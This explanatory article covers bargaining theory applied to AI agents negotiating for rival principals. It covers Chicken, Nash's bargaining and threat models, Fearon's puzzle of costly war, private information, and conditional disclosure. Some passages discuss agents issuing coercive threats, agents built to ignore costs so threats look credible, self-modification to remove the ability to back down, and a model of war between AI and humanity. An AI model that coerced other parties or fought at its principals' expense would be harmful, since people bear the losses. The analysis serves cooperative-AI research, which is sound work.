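# Bargaining, threats and conflict between AI systems, and how the cost of conflict shapes agreements

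## What bargaining and conflict between AI systems mean

AI systems increasingly act for people, companies and governments, whose interests often conflict. When two such systems claim something they cannot both have in full, they may agree to divide it, one may threaten the other, or they may fight in a way that harms both. Most of the theory about such disputes comes from economics and international relations, where researchers have long studied how unions and employers, buyers and sellers, and rival states reach agreement or fail to. A young field called cooperative AI applies this theory to AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) described the field's aim as helping humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

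### A dispute over computing capacity

Suppose a drug company and a film studio jointly own a data centre where 100 racks of processors will be free next month. Each rack is worth $1,000 for the month to either company, so $100,000 is at stake. Each company authorises an AI system to negotiate and sign an agreement for it. The company is the principal, the party on whose behalf another acts, and the AI system is its agent.

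The simplest ending is a deal, such as 50 racks each. Whether an agent should accept a deal depends on the disagreement outcome (also called the outside option), which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here, an unresolved claim goes to court, the racks stand idle for the month, and each company pays $10,000 in legal fees.

Now the studio's agent announces that it will go to court unless it gets 80 racks. This is a threat, meaning a declared intention to harm another party unless it meets a demand, even though carrying it out would also harm the threatener. The economist Schelling (1960) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone making this kind of threat would have no incentive to carry it out when the time came, and relies on the prospect of mutual harm to move the other side. If the drug company's agent believes the threat, it does better to take 20 racks than to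 lose $10,000. But it may have made the same demand. The two agents would then be demanding 160 racks when there are only 100, and both companies would end up in court.

If each agent can only insist on 80 racks or yield, the dispute has the payoffs below, in thousands of dollars, with the studio's first. An agent that yields gets half the racks if the other also yields, and 20 racks if the other insists.

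| | Drug company's agent yields | Drug company's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Studio's agent yields | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Studio's agent insists | 80, 20 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. They analyse it mainly using the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. The equal split is not an equilibrium, because either agent could switch to insisting and get 80 instead of 50. The court battle is not one either, because either agent could yield and gain 20 instead of losing 10. The two outcomes in which one agent insists and the other yields are both equilibria, but each agent prefers the one in which it insists, and the payoffs give no basis for predicting which will occur.

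In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If the other side insists with probability *q*, yielding brings an average of 50 − 30*q*, in thousands of dollars, and insisting brings 80 − 90*q*. These are equal when *q* is one half, so each agent insists half the time. They then meet in court one time in four, and each company can expect $35,000, compared with $50,000 from an equal split. Two agents can therefore end up in court, the worst outcome in the table, without either having miscalculated. They also end up there if each aims for the lopsided equilibrium that favours it.

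Talking does not reliably help. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when one player in Chicken announces that it will drive straight on, the other has every reason to pretend not to hear or believe it. Each player would swerve to avoid a crash if it knew for certain that the other would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of failed cooperation, each side by contrast does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

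A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The court battle is wasteful in the sense that moving from it to any other cell is a Pareto improvement. No Pareto improvement is possible from the equal split, and the same is true of the 80–20 split, where the drug company could gain only at the studio's expense. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement, and it can include grossly unfair ones.

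### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

The two companies could have agreed on the first day to whatever the court eventually decides about the racks, and avoided the legal fees and the idle month. The same is true of strikes and wars, yet scholars of conflict took a surprisingly long time to make this point central to their subject.

Schelling, who did much of the groundwork, wrote that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", meaning that what one side can achieve depends heavily on what the other side chooses to do. He defined winning as gaining by one's own values, which the adversary may do too, so a successful labour strike might be one that never takes place. He thought pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*,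 he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, who had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist but had thought them separable until he read the book.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. They count 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority of these the players have some common interest.

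The political scientist Fearon (1995) stated the puzzle in its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off reaching the same final result without it. This holds even when both expect to gain more than they lose, a case that many historians thought needed no special explanation. In his example, two parties must divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each, so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. An explanation of war has to show what keeps the parties from finding such a split or agreeing to it. Powell (2006) calls this the "inefficiency puzzle of war". Fearon's main answers were that each side has private information it may gain by misrepresenting, and that the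 parties may be unable to bind themselves to a deal.

Fearon wrote about states, but the $100 example requires only two parties who can compare outcomes, would lose something by fighting, and can divide the stakes. The assumption that the parties calculate rationally is harder to carry over to AI. Schelling warned that theory built on this assumption might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same doubt about AI systems, because training may leave them with a mix of decision rules that no simple set of preferences describes. If so, they may fight for reasons that Fearon's account does not cover.

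### How researchers define conflict

Three surveys set out most of the research questions, but they define the subject's scope differently. Clifton's research agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, concentrates on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It covers the credibility of promises and threats, peaceful ways to bargain, the training of AI systems alongside one another, and the philosophy of rational choice. Clifton wants to start early because the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable. He also thinks catastrophic failures could occur between humans who merely use powerful AI tools.

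Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, cover a wider range of cases, from self-driving cars in traffic to preparation for pandemics. They call getting an AI agent to want what its principal wants a "vertical" problem, usually known as alignment, and getting several principals, or their agents, to work together when their wishes differ a "horizontal" one. They found that machine learning had neglected horizontal problems in favour of games such as chess, Go and poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By their rough count, 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with about 2 percent in economics papers.

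In the most recent of the three, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of failure that can occur when many AI agents interact. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that people did not want, such as price-fixing. Hammond and colleagues stress that alignment does not prevent conflict. The drug company's agent and the studio's agent would still compete for the same racks even if each served its owner perfectly.

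Hammond and colleagues also give the broadest definition of conflict. They count any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have gained at nobody's expense, so long as the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. This covers war, lawsuits, the exhaustion of a shared fishery and a race among governments to weaken their laws. Clifton's agenda uses the term "cooperation failures" for a class of potentially catastrophic inefficiencies that includes destructive conflict and coercion. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a later essay by Clifton about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), is more exact. It calls conflict costly when all the agents involved would prefer a particular other outcome to the one they got. This is slightly stricter than being off the frontier, because every agent must prefer the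 alternative. The difference disappears when the parties can pay one another, because whoever gains can share the gain with the others.

These definitions all fit the court battle, but they fit a successful threat less well. If the drug company's agent gives in and takes 20 racks, nothing is wasted and the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. By the formal definition, no conflict has occurred, although Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict. Dafoe and colleagues use a separate word, coercion, for trying to get something from another party through threats or force. It makes sense to keep coercion and conflict apart, because a successful threat moves wealth from one party to another, whereas an executed threat, one carried out after the target refuses, destroys it. Clifton notes that executing a threat also harms the threatener, through the direct cost of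 doing harm and sometimes through retaliation or legal action.

### Two measures of severity

The severity of conflict is how much worse off it leaves each party than a peaceful division of the same stakes would. In the data-centre dispute, the court battle leaves each company $10,000 poorer, while an equal split would have left each $50,000 richer, so the severity is $60,000 for each company.

The companies value the outcomes this way, but their agents may not. Suppose the idle month also delays a clinical trial, which costs the drug company a further $400,000, and nobody included the trial in its agent's objective. The severity is now $460,000 as the principal values it but still $60,000 as the agent does, so the agent will bargain exactly as before. An agent can also overestimate the severity. If it had orders to keep the company out of court no matter what, it would treat a lawsuit as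 a catastrophe and accept 20 racks whenever the other side insisted. That would cost its principal $30,000 compared with an equal split, even though no conflict took place.

AI agents decide what to demand and concede based on their own valuation of a conflict, whereas the principals' valuation measures the harm to the people concerned. A more destructive conflict will therefore make the agents more careful only if their own valuation takes the destruction into account.

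Clifton considers the extreme case, in which conflict is costly to humans but not to the AI systems fighting it. Fearon had made a similar exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Two agents whose objectives rewarded harming each other might find no settlement that both preferred to fighting. Their conflict would then no longer be puzzling, and they would have no reason to stop. In a milder human version, leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon considered this mechanism very important in practice but set it aside to study the harder case.

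A principal might create such a gap deliberately. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue after a car accident more convincingly than the driver it insures can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Similarly, the studio could make its agent's threat to go to court more believable by giving the agent an objective that leaves out legal fees.

### What may be new with AI

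Much of this would also be true if the two companies had sent human lawyers instead of AI systems. Clifton names three abilities that machine intelligence may change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modeling other agents. Copying and speed, which Hammond and colleagues discuss, also belong on the list.

Developers can duplicate software at almost no cost, so the drug company and the studio may well be using copies of the same model. Each copy could then reason that the other will probably choose as it does. That leaves two cells in the Chicken table, both yielding or both insisting, and both yielding is better. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, while others reject it. Copies that do not reason this way and share a habit of insisting would clash every time. In either case, different instructions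 from their principals would make the copies less alike.

Inspection could make AI agents easier to trust than human negotiators, because they consist of code that another agent could in principle read before making an agreement. It could also make them more dangerous by giving them more reason to commit to a reckless course. Clifton uses the example of a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window to prove that swerving is impossible, which is less useful if the other driver cannot see it. On the other hand, a party under close watch will find it harder to build a doomsday device in secret. Such inspection would be limited for now, since today's AI agents run on neural networks that even their developers can only partly interpret.

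An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor could remove its own ability to back down, or bind itself to something useful. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system credibly committing to erase any private information that another party reveals to it, which no person can do at will. Agents might also adopt surrogate goals, which are added to draw threats away from what their principals care about.

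Two AI agents could exchange offers, threats and retaliation before either principal learned of the dispute. Automated systems already react to one another quickly in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. Trading stopped for a time that day, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses in other settings where AI systems adapt to one another.

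## How the cost of conflict sets the range of acceptable deals

An agent that must either accept an offer or fight will accept any offer worth more to it than fighting. In Fearon's $100 example, neither party would therefore take less than $30. A general version of the example shows how each side's minimum, and the set of deals both would accept, change with the cost of fighting.

### The bargaining range

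Let A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B does with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *cA* and B an amount *cB*, whoever wins.

On average, then, fighting is worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B. A should accept any peaceful share above *p* − *cA*. If A takes a share *x*, B keeps 1 − *x*, which is better for B than fighting as long as *x* is below *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a fight whenever A's share is between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is *cA* + *cB*.

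Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict with B, and the winner takes everything at stake. If fighting costs each side 10 percent of the stakes, A will accept no less than 50 percent of them and B will concede no more than 70 percent. If fighting costs each side 30 percent, the range of acceptable deals widens to between 30 and 90 percent for A, so A could end up with a much worse deal or a much better one.

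The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined cost of conflict, *cA* + *cB*. The shares in a peaceful deal add up to 1, whereas the payoffs the two sides expect from fighting add up to 1 − *cA* − *cB*.

Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. A fight that costs each side $10 million counts as 0.1 in a dispute over $100 million and 0.5 in a dispute over $20 million. So the range of acceptable deals is wide when the parties have little to gain from winning, even if a fight would do only modest damage. In the data-centre dispute, the range covers every possible division, because even a company that got no racks would be $10,000 better off than in court.

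### Where in the range a deal falls

A wide range gives the parties many possible deals and more to argue about. The standard answer to which deal they will reach comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. He described those preferences by utility, a numerical scale on which a person values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes.

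Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. The two should not pass up a deal that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Rescaling either person's utility should not affect the deal, since the choice of units is arbitrary. Finally, they should still choose the same deal if some of the deals they didn't choose are removed, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

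The only rule that meets all of these conditions selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would give a larger product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge along the line where gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would require the deal that gives 1 to each side. By the last condition, that deal is still the one selected when the unavailable points are removed.

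In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, but each is measured on a separate scale, so the two gains can't be compared. If they could also pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to its amount, maximizing the product would give them equal profits in money.

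If both sides gain equally from avoiding conflict, the deal falls at the midpoint of the bargaining range. A's share is then *p* + (*cB* − *cA*)/2, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *cA* and *cB* are each side's cost of conflict. When A has a 60 percent chance of winning and both sides face the same cost, A gets 0.6 whether that cost is 0.1 or 0.3. Raising both costs by the same amount widens the range without moving the deal.

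Unequal costs shift the midpoint of the range in favor of the side with the lower cost. With even odds, a cost of 0.1 for A and a cost of 0.3 for B, A's share can range from 0.4 to 0.8, and A gets 0.6 at the midpoint. If B's cost were also 0.1, A would get 0.5. Being able to do an extra 0.2 of damage to B therefore gains A 0.1 in the deal, but it also doubles the combined loss if talks fail, from 0.2 to 0.4.

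The formula also shows how much a principal can gain from an agent that ignores the cost of fighting. With even odds and a cost of 0.2 on each side, the Nash solution is an equal split. If A's agent ignores its side's cost, and B's agent knows this, the range of acceptable shares for A shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.7, and A's share rises to 0.6. A's principal still bears the full 0.2 if the two agents fight.

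### Choosing what to threaten

So far, neither side has been able to influence how much damage a fight would do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) removes that restriction. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes Nash's model in two stages. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if there is no agreement. These two threats together determine the disagreement outcome, and the Nash solution then divides the gains over that outcome. Because the second stage always ends in a deal, neither side expects to carry out its threat, and each chooses its threat only for its effect on the division.

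The model applies only where parties can commit to their threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who distinguished variable threats, which a party chooses and commits to, from fixed threats, where the situation alone determines what happens without an agreement.

For two parties who can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai give a formula for the result. Each side starts with half of the largest total that the two can produce together, and the weaker side then makes a payment to the stronger one. The payment is half the amount by which the stronger side would finish ahead if each side cared only about beating the other and both played well.

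In the data-centre dispute, the largest total is $100,000, so each company starts with $50,000. An agent that cared only about coming out ahead would always insist. If both insist, each company loses $10,000 and neither is ahead, so no payment is due and they split the racks equally. Suppose instead that going to court would cost the drug company another $20,000. The studio would then be $20,000 ahead after a court battle, so it gets $60,000 and the drug company gets $40,000.

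The delayed clinical trial from the earlier example would add $400,000 to the drug company's loss in court. Suppose its agent takes this into account. If the studio insists, insisting too would leave the company $400,000 worse off than the studio, while yielding would leave it only $60,000 worse off. The company then does best to make no threat, and the studio gets 80 racks. The company would get a better deal if its agent didn't know about the trial, as long as the dispute never reached court.

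A threat is worth making only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. If carrying it out would reduce the target's payoff by 0.3 and the threatener's by 0.1, making the threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference, or 0.1. A threat that would hurt both equally gains the threatener nothing, however severe it is.

Nash's conditions describe a reasonable agreement, but hard bargainers may not reach it. Abreu and Pearce support Nash's solution in a different way, by studying two parties who affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate and who can sign binding contracts. If both parties are fully rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that either party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. Rational parties imitate such types, which leads to a war of attrition. As the chance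 of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the division approaches the one in Nash's threat model. Either side can secure nearly its share of that division by demanding it in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side concedes. Abreu and Pearce note that without binding contracts, a wide range of outcomes becomes possible again.

### When fighting destroys the stakes

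A fixed cost describes legal fees better than war, which tends to ruin the territory, factories or computers that the sides are fighting over. Suppose that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes and the winner takes what remains. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. The range for A's share runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and its width is *d*. The Nash solution, again the midpoint, gives A a share of (1 + (1 − *d*)(2*p* − 1))/2.

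For a side with an 80 percent chance of winning, the formulas give these results:

| Fraction destroyed | Fighting is worth to A | Fighting is worth to B | Range for A's share | A's Nash share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 only | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64–0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40–0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.98 | 0.53 |

When conflict would destroy almost all of the prize, the stronger side loses nearly all of its advantage in bargaining. It expects to win more often, so it loses more when the prize shrinks. In the earlier formula, destruction reduces A's expected payoff from fighting by *pd* and B's by only (1 − *p*)*d*. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) expresses the same division as a weighted average, in which the two sides divide the fraction of the prize that would survive conflict in proportion to their chances of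 winning, and split the fraction that conflict would destroy equally.

Equal fixed costs therefore don't change the division, while costs that fall mainly on the weaker side help the stronger one. Destruction of the prize itself helps the weaker side. In the table, B's share grows from 0.26 to 0.47 as the fraction destroyed rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A weaker party might thus have reason to resist a measure that makes war less destructive, even though both sides would suffer less if war came.

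How destructive a war would be also affects how much the sides spend preparing for it. In a version of Skaperdas's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on arms, and the two sides then settle by the Nash bargaining solution. Each side does best to spend a quarter of the part of the prize that would survive a war. Each therefore spends 20 percent of the prize's value on arms that neither uses if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but only 2.5 percent if war would destroy nine tenths.

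*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies this version of the model to AI systems and humanity. In one example, the two sides have even odds of winning and war destroys a fifth of all resources, so war is worth 0.4 to each side. A's share can go as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), or 0.6 in the example. The paper instead gives the top of the range as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's own value for war. Goldstein also observes that the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power becomes extreme, as when people step on ant-hills. As *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, the range narrows to a single deal in which the stronger side takes everything. The weaker side's share depends on whether it could sometimes win or could make war more destructive.

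### What the model assumes

These results rest on three assumptions: both sides know *p*, both are risk-neutral (they value a gamble at its average payoff), and they can divide the stakes at any point.

Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. If fighting costs each side 0.1, both refuse any share below 0.6, so no division satisfies them. If it costs each side 0.3, both would accept 0.4, so some divisions are acceptable to both. In general, such divisions exist as long as the two estimates add up to less than 1 + *cA* + *cB*. Higher costs leave room for more disagreement about who would win, though it is less clear whether they make fighting rarer overall. Fearon adds that at most one of two conflicting estimates can be right. Rational parties should therefore know that some deal would leave both better off, even when their estimates imply that none exists.

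The range of acceptable deals depends on each side's attitude to risk, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes based on Fearon's model, gives an example in which A has a 40 percent chance of winning and each side's cost is 0.2. If both sides are risk-neutral, they can agree on any share for A from 0.2 to 0.6. If both dislike risk, so that each side's utility is the square root of its share, the range widens to 0.04 to 0.84. If both mildly enjoy risk, with utility equal to the share raised to the power 1.5, it narrows to about 0.34 to 0.46. With utility equal to the square of the share, no acceptable deal exists. Fearon doubts that many leaders have loved risk this much and names Hitler as a possible exception. Skaperdas shows that diminishing returns widen the range just as a dislike of risk does, because a winner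 who takes all the land has more than it can use well while the loser has too little.

Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals but weakens the risk-averse party's bargaining position. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each bargainer chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that talks collapse. The more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same result. For example, if A's utility is the square root of its share, B is risk-neutral, and both get nothing if talks fail, A gets a third instead of a half.

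Some stakes are hard to divide. If A can only get everything or nothing, a range from 0.5 to 0.7 contains no deal. Fearon accepts this as a possible explanation for war but finds it less convincing than private information or the difficulty of making binding agreements. Parties can often settle such a dispute with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Two risk-neutral parties would accept a lottery that gives A the whole prize with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 as readily as a division in the same proportion. Custom may rule out such arrangements. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating kings would have been politically unworkable. Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that a bargaining range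 exists even when the stakes are indivisible, but that the parties lack a way to commit themselves to the outcome.

### Rival standards of fairness

The Nash solution is only one way to pick a point in the range. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) compares it with three others that AI agents might use. The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, and the utilitarian solution maximises their total. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it, gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for.

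The rules give different divisions when the sides value the stakes differently and cannot pay each other. Suppose each rack is worth $1,000 to the studio but $3,000 to the drug company, and failed talks leave both with nothing. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each company 50 racks. The egalitarian solution gives the studio 75 and the drug company 25, so each gains $75,000. The utilitarian solution gives all 100 to the drug company. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require a common scale for the two sides' gains, which Nash designed his rule to avoid.

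The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which the Nash solution first awards each player 0.7. Adding possible deals without removing any changes the awards to 0.8 and 0.65, so the second player gets less. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this result and replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition that prevents it.

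Bargaining rules also differ in how much they reward the power to do harm. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that can buy weapons before dividing a piece of land. Under the egalitarian rule, a side that arms gets the full benefit of its stronger position, while both sides share the loss from a smaller surplus. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, each side gives up the same amount from the best result it could have had, which makes weapons less useful in bargaining. When the two sides are alike, both do best of these three rules under equal sacrifice, second best under Kalai-Smorodinsky and worst under the egalitarian rule. When the sides are very different, or the land matters little, no rule is best for both.

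Two agents can each follow a defensible rule and still fail to agree. In the example with unequal values, a studio agent that follows the egalitarian rule asks for 75 racks, and a drug company agent that follows the Nash solution asks for 50. These demands are incompatible because they add up to 125 racks and there are only 100.

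## Why parties that could both gain from a deal still fight

Different fairness rules are one reason agents can miss a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's two main explanations for war were private information and the inability to make binding agreements. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays on conflict between AI systems, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) add miscoordination, in which the sides could have reached a peaceful outcome but made incompatible choices. They argue that these three causes account for almost every costly conflict between rational agents, meaning agents that choose whatever they expect to work out best on average.

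### Private information

Suppose the court in the data-centre dispute will award all 100 racks to one company instead of leaving them idle, and each company has an even chance of winning. Going to court costs the studio $10,000. It costs the drug company $40,000 if the dispute would delay a clinical trial and $10,000 if it wouldn't, and only the drug company knows which.

The studio's agent can make one final offer. With no trial at stake, court is worth $40,000 to the drug company, so its agent will accept no fewer than 40 racks. With a trial at stake, court is worth $10,000, and its agent will accept as few as 10. An offer of 40 racks guarantees the studio $60,000. An offer of 10 earns it $90,000 if the drug company accepts, but an average of $40,000 if the case goes to court. The low offer earns more on average whenever the chance of a trial is above 40 percent. At 50 percent it earns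 an average of $65,000, so the studio's agent should make it, even though it leads to court half the time.

The drug company's agent could say that no trial is at stake, but it would have just as much reason to say so if one were. The studio's agent therefore learns nothing from the claim.

AI systems trained to negotiate may already be failing to reach deals that both sides could gain from. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues trained one agent to negotiate by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) and another to imitate people. Neither side in a negotiation had full information about the other. The reinforcement learning agent failed to reach agreement with people more often than the imitator did.

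### Uncertainty about costs and about strength

The companies in this example bargain through a single final offer, but they could also exchange counteroffers or bring in a mediator, and another procedure might keep them out of court. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) examines all possible procedures at once by using the revelation principle, a theorem in economics. It states that if the parties can reach an outcome in equilibrium under any procedure, they can also reach it under one in which each side simply reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no truthful procedure of this kind guarantees peace, no procedure does. Fey and Ramsay assumed that either side can always reject a deal and fight.

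If the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, some procedure can always guarantee peace. In the data-centre dispute, an arbitrator could propose giving each company 50 racks, to match their known chances of winning. Both would prefer this to court, whatever a trial would cost them.

Such a settlement cannot give a side more for being more willing to fight. If the drug company got more racks when it had no trial at stake, it would always deny having one. Fey and Ramsay proved that a side can expect to gain from having lower costs of fighting only if there is some risk of war. They also showed that, under any procedure, lower costs never make a side less likely to fight.

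Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equals have even odds. A strong side therefore expects to win 65 percent of the time, and it will not settle for less than 0.65 minus its cost of fighting. Because a weak side can pretend to be strong, a procedure that guarantees peace must give a side the same average share whether it is weak or strong. Each side must then expect at least 0.65 minus its own cost. These minimums add up to 1.3 minus the combined costs, which is more than the whole prize if the combined costs are below 0.3. In that case, no procedure can guarantee peace.

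Fey and Ramsay proved the general version of this result. The threshold depends on what each side might be hiding and on how strength affects the odds of winning, but not on the bargaining procedure. If the combined cost of fighting reaches the threshold, some procedure can guarantee peace. If it falls below, an outsider could cover the shortfall with a subsidy. In the example, a subsidy of 0.1 would be enough if fighting cost each side 0.1.

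When two sides are unsure of each other's strength, both can have good reason to expect more than half the prize from fighting, so the least they would each accept can add up to more than the whole. This cannot happen when both know the odds and are unsure only of each other's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference with two cases. In the 1930s Britain had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

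The theorem concerns only whether a procedure can rule out war altogether, so a procedure that fails might still make war very unlikely. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Fey and Ramsay looked for the best procedure when each side knows only what war is worth to itself and that war is wasteful overall. If all such combinations of values are equally likely, no procedure can guarantee peace. The best one settles the disputes in which war would waste the most and lets the sides fight when it would waste little.

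### Disclosing information on conditions

Private information would cause less conflict if parties could prove what they know. The strongest would want to reveal their strength to get a better deal. Opponents would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so the next strongest would want to reveal theirs too, and so on until only the weakest had any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

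Unravelling can fail when the proof reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing territory. One has an army of unknown strength and a weak point in one of two places. The other would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it will not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the weak point. A country with a strong army may therefore keep the inspectors out, even though its opponent may then assume that the army is weak. If the opponent thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country rejects, and they go to war.

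DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which each party commits to reveal its information only if the other has committed to reveal its own and to carry out an agreed settlement. In the example, the country with the hidden weak point would admit inspectors only if its opponent could not use what the inspectors learned for a sneak attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that if parties can make such commitments, there is always an equilibrium with an efficient outcome. If a party submits a different commitment, the others give it no information and act to keep its payoff as low as they can.

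Computer programs that read each other's code could make these commitments, but they could get stuck in an endless loop. If each program discloses only after checking that the other would disclose, neither ever finishes checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs occasionally disclose and cooperate without checking, using a shared random signal so that they do so at the same time. The loop then always ends, though a dishonest opponent can exploit the programs slightly.

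Conditional disclosure requires each party to prove that the code it shows really controls its behaviour, and to show that code without revealing the information it wants to protect. The parties could put copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment, where the copies could inspect each other fully but report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. The developers would probably have to coordinate too, since independently trained neural networks may not be able to read each other's commitments. Finally, the agents must aim for the same settlement, and conditional disclosure does not determine which one. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough, or can bind themselves firmly enough, to meet these conditions.

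### Agreements that will not hold

Parties who know everything relevant about each other may still fight if they cannot trust a deal to last. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site they cannot divide, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound the loser to the result. The same problem arises when one side expects to become stronger. The weaker that side is now, the more reason its opponent has to fight before the balance changes.

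Suppose the data centre has racks free for two months, and the studio (A) will have a much better legal AI next month. Each company values one month's use of the racks at 1. A's chance of winning in court is *p1* now and *p2* next month. A case now would settle who gets the racks for both months and would cost the drug company (B) *c1*. A case next month would cost B *c2*.

If B goes to court now, it can expect 2(1 − *p1*) − *c1*. If it waits, the most A can give it this month is all the racks, worth 1. If A makes the offer next month, it will offer B only what court would then be worth to B, which is 1 − *p2* − *c2*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2 − *p2* − *c2*. B does better to go to court now when

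*p2* + *c2* > 2*p1* + *c1*.

If A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, B's choice depends on its costs as follows:

| B's cost now | B's cost next month | Value of fighting now | Highest value of waiting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.10 | Fights |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.10 | Waits |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Fights |

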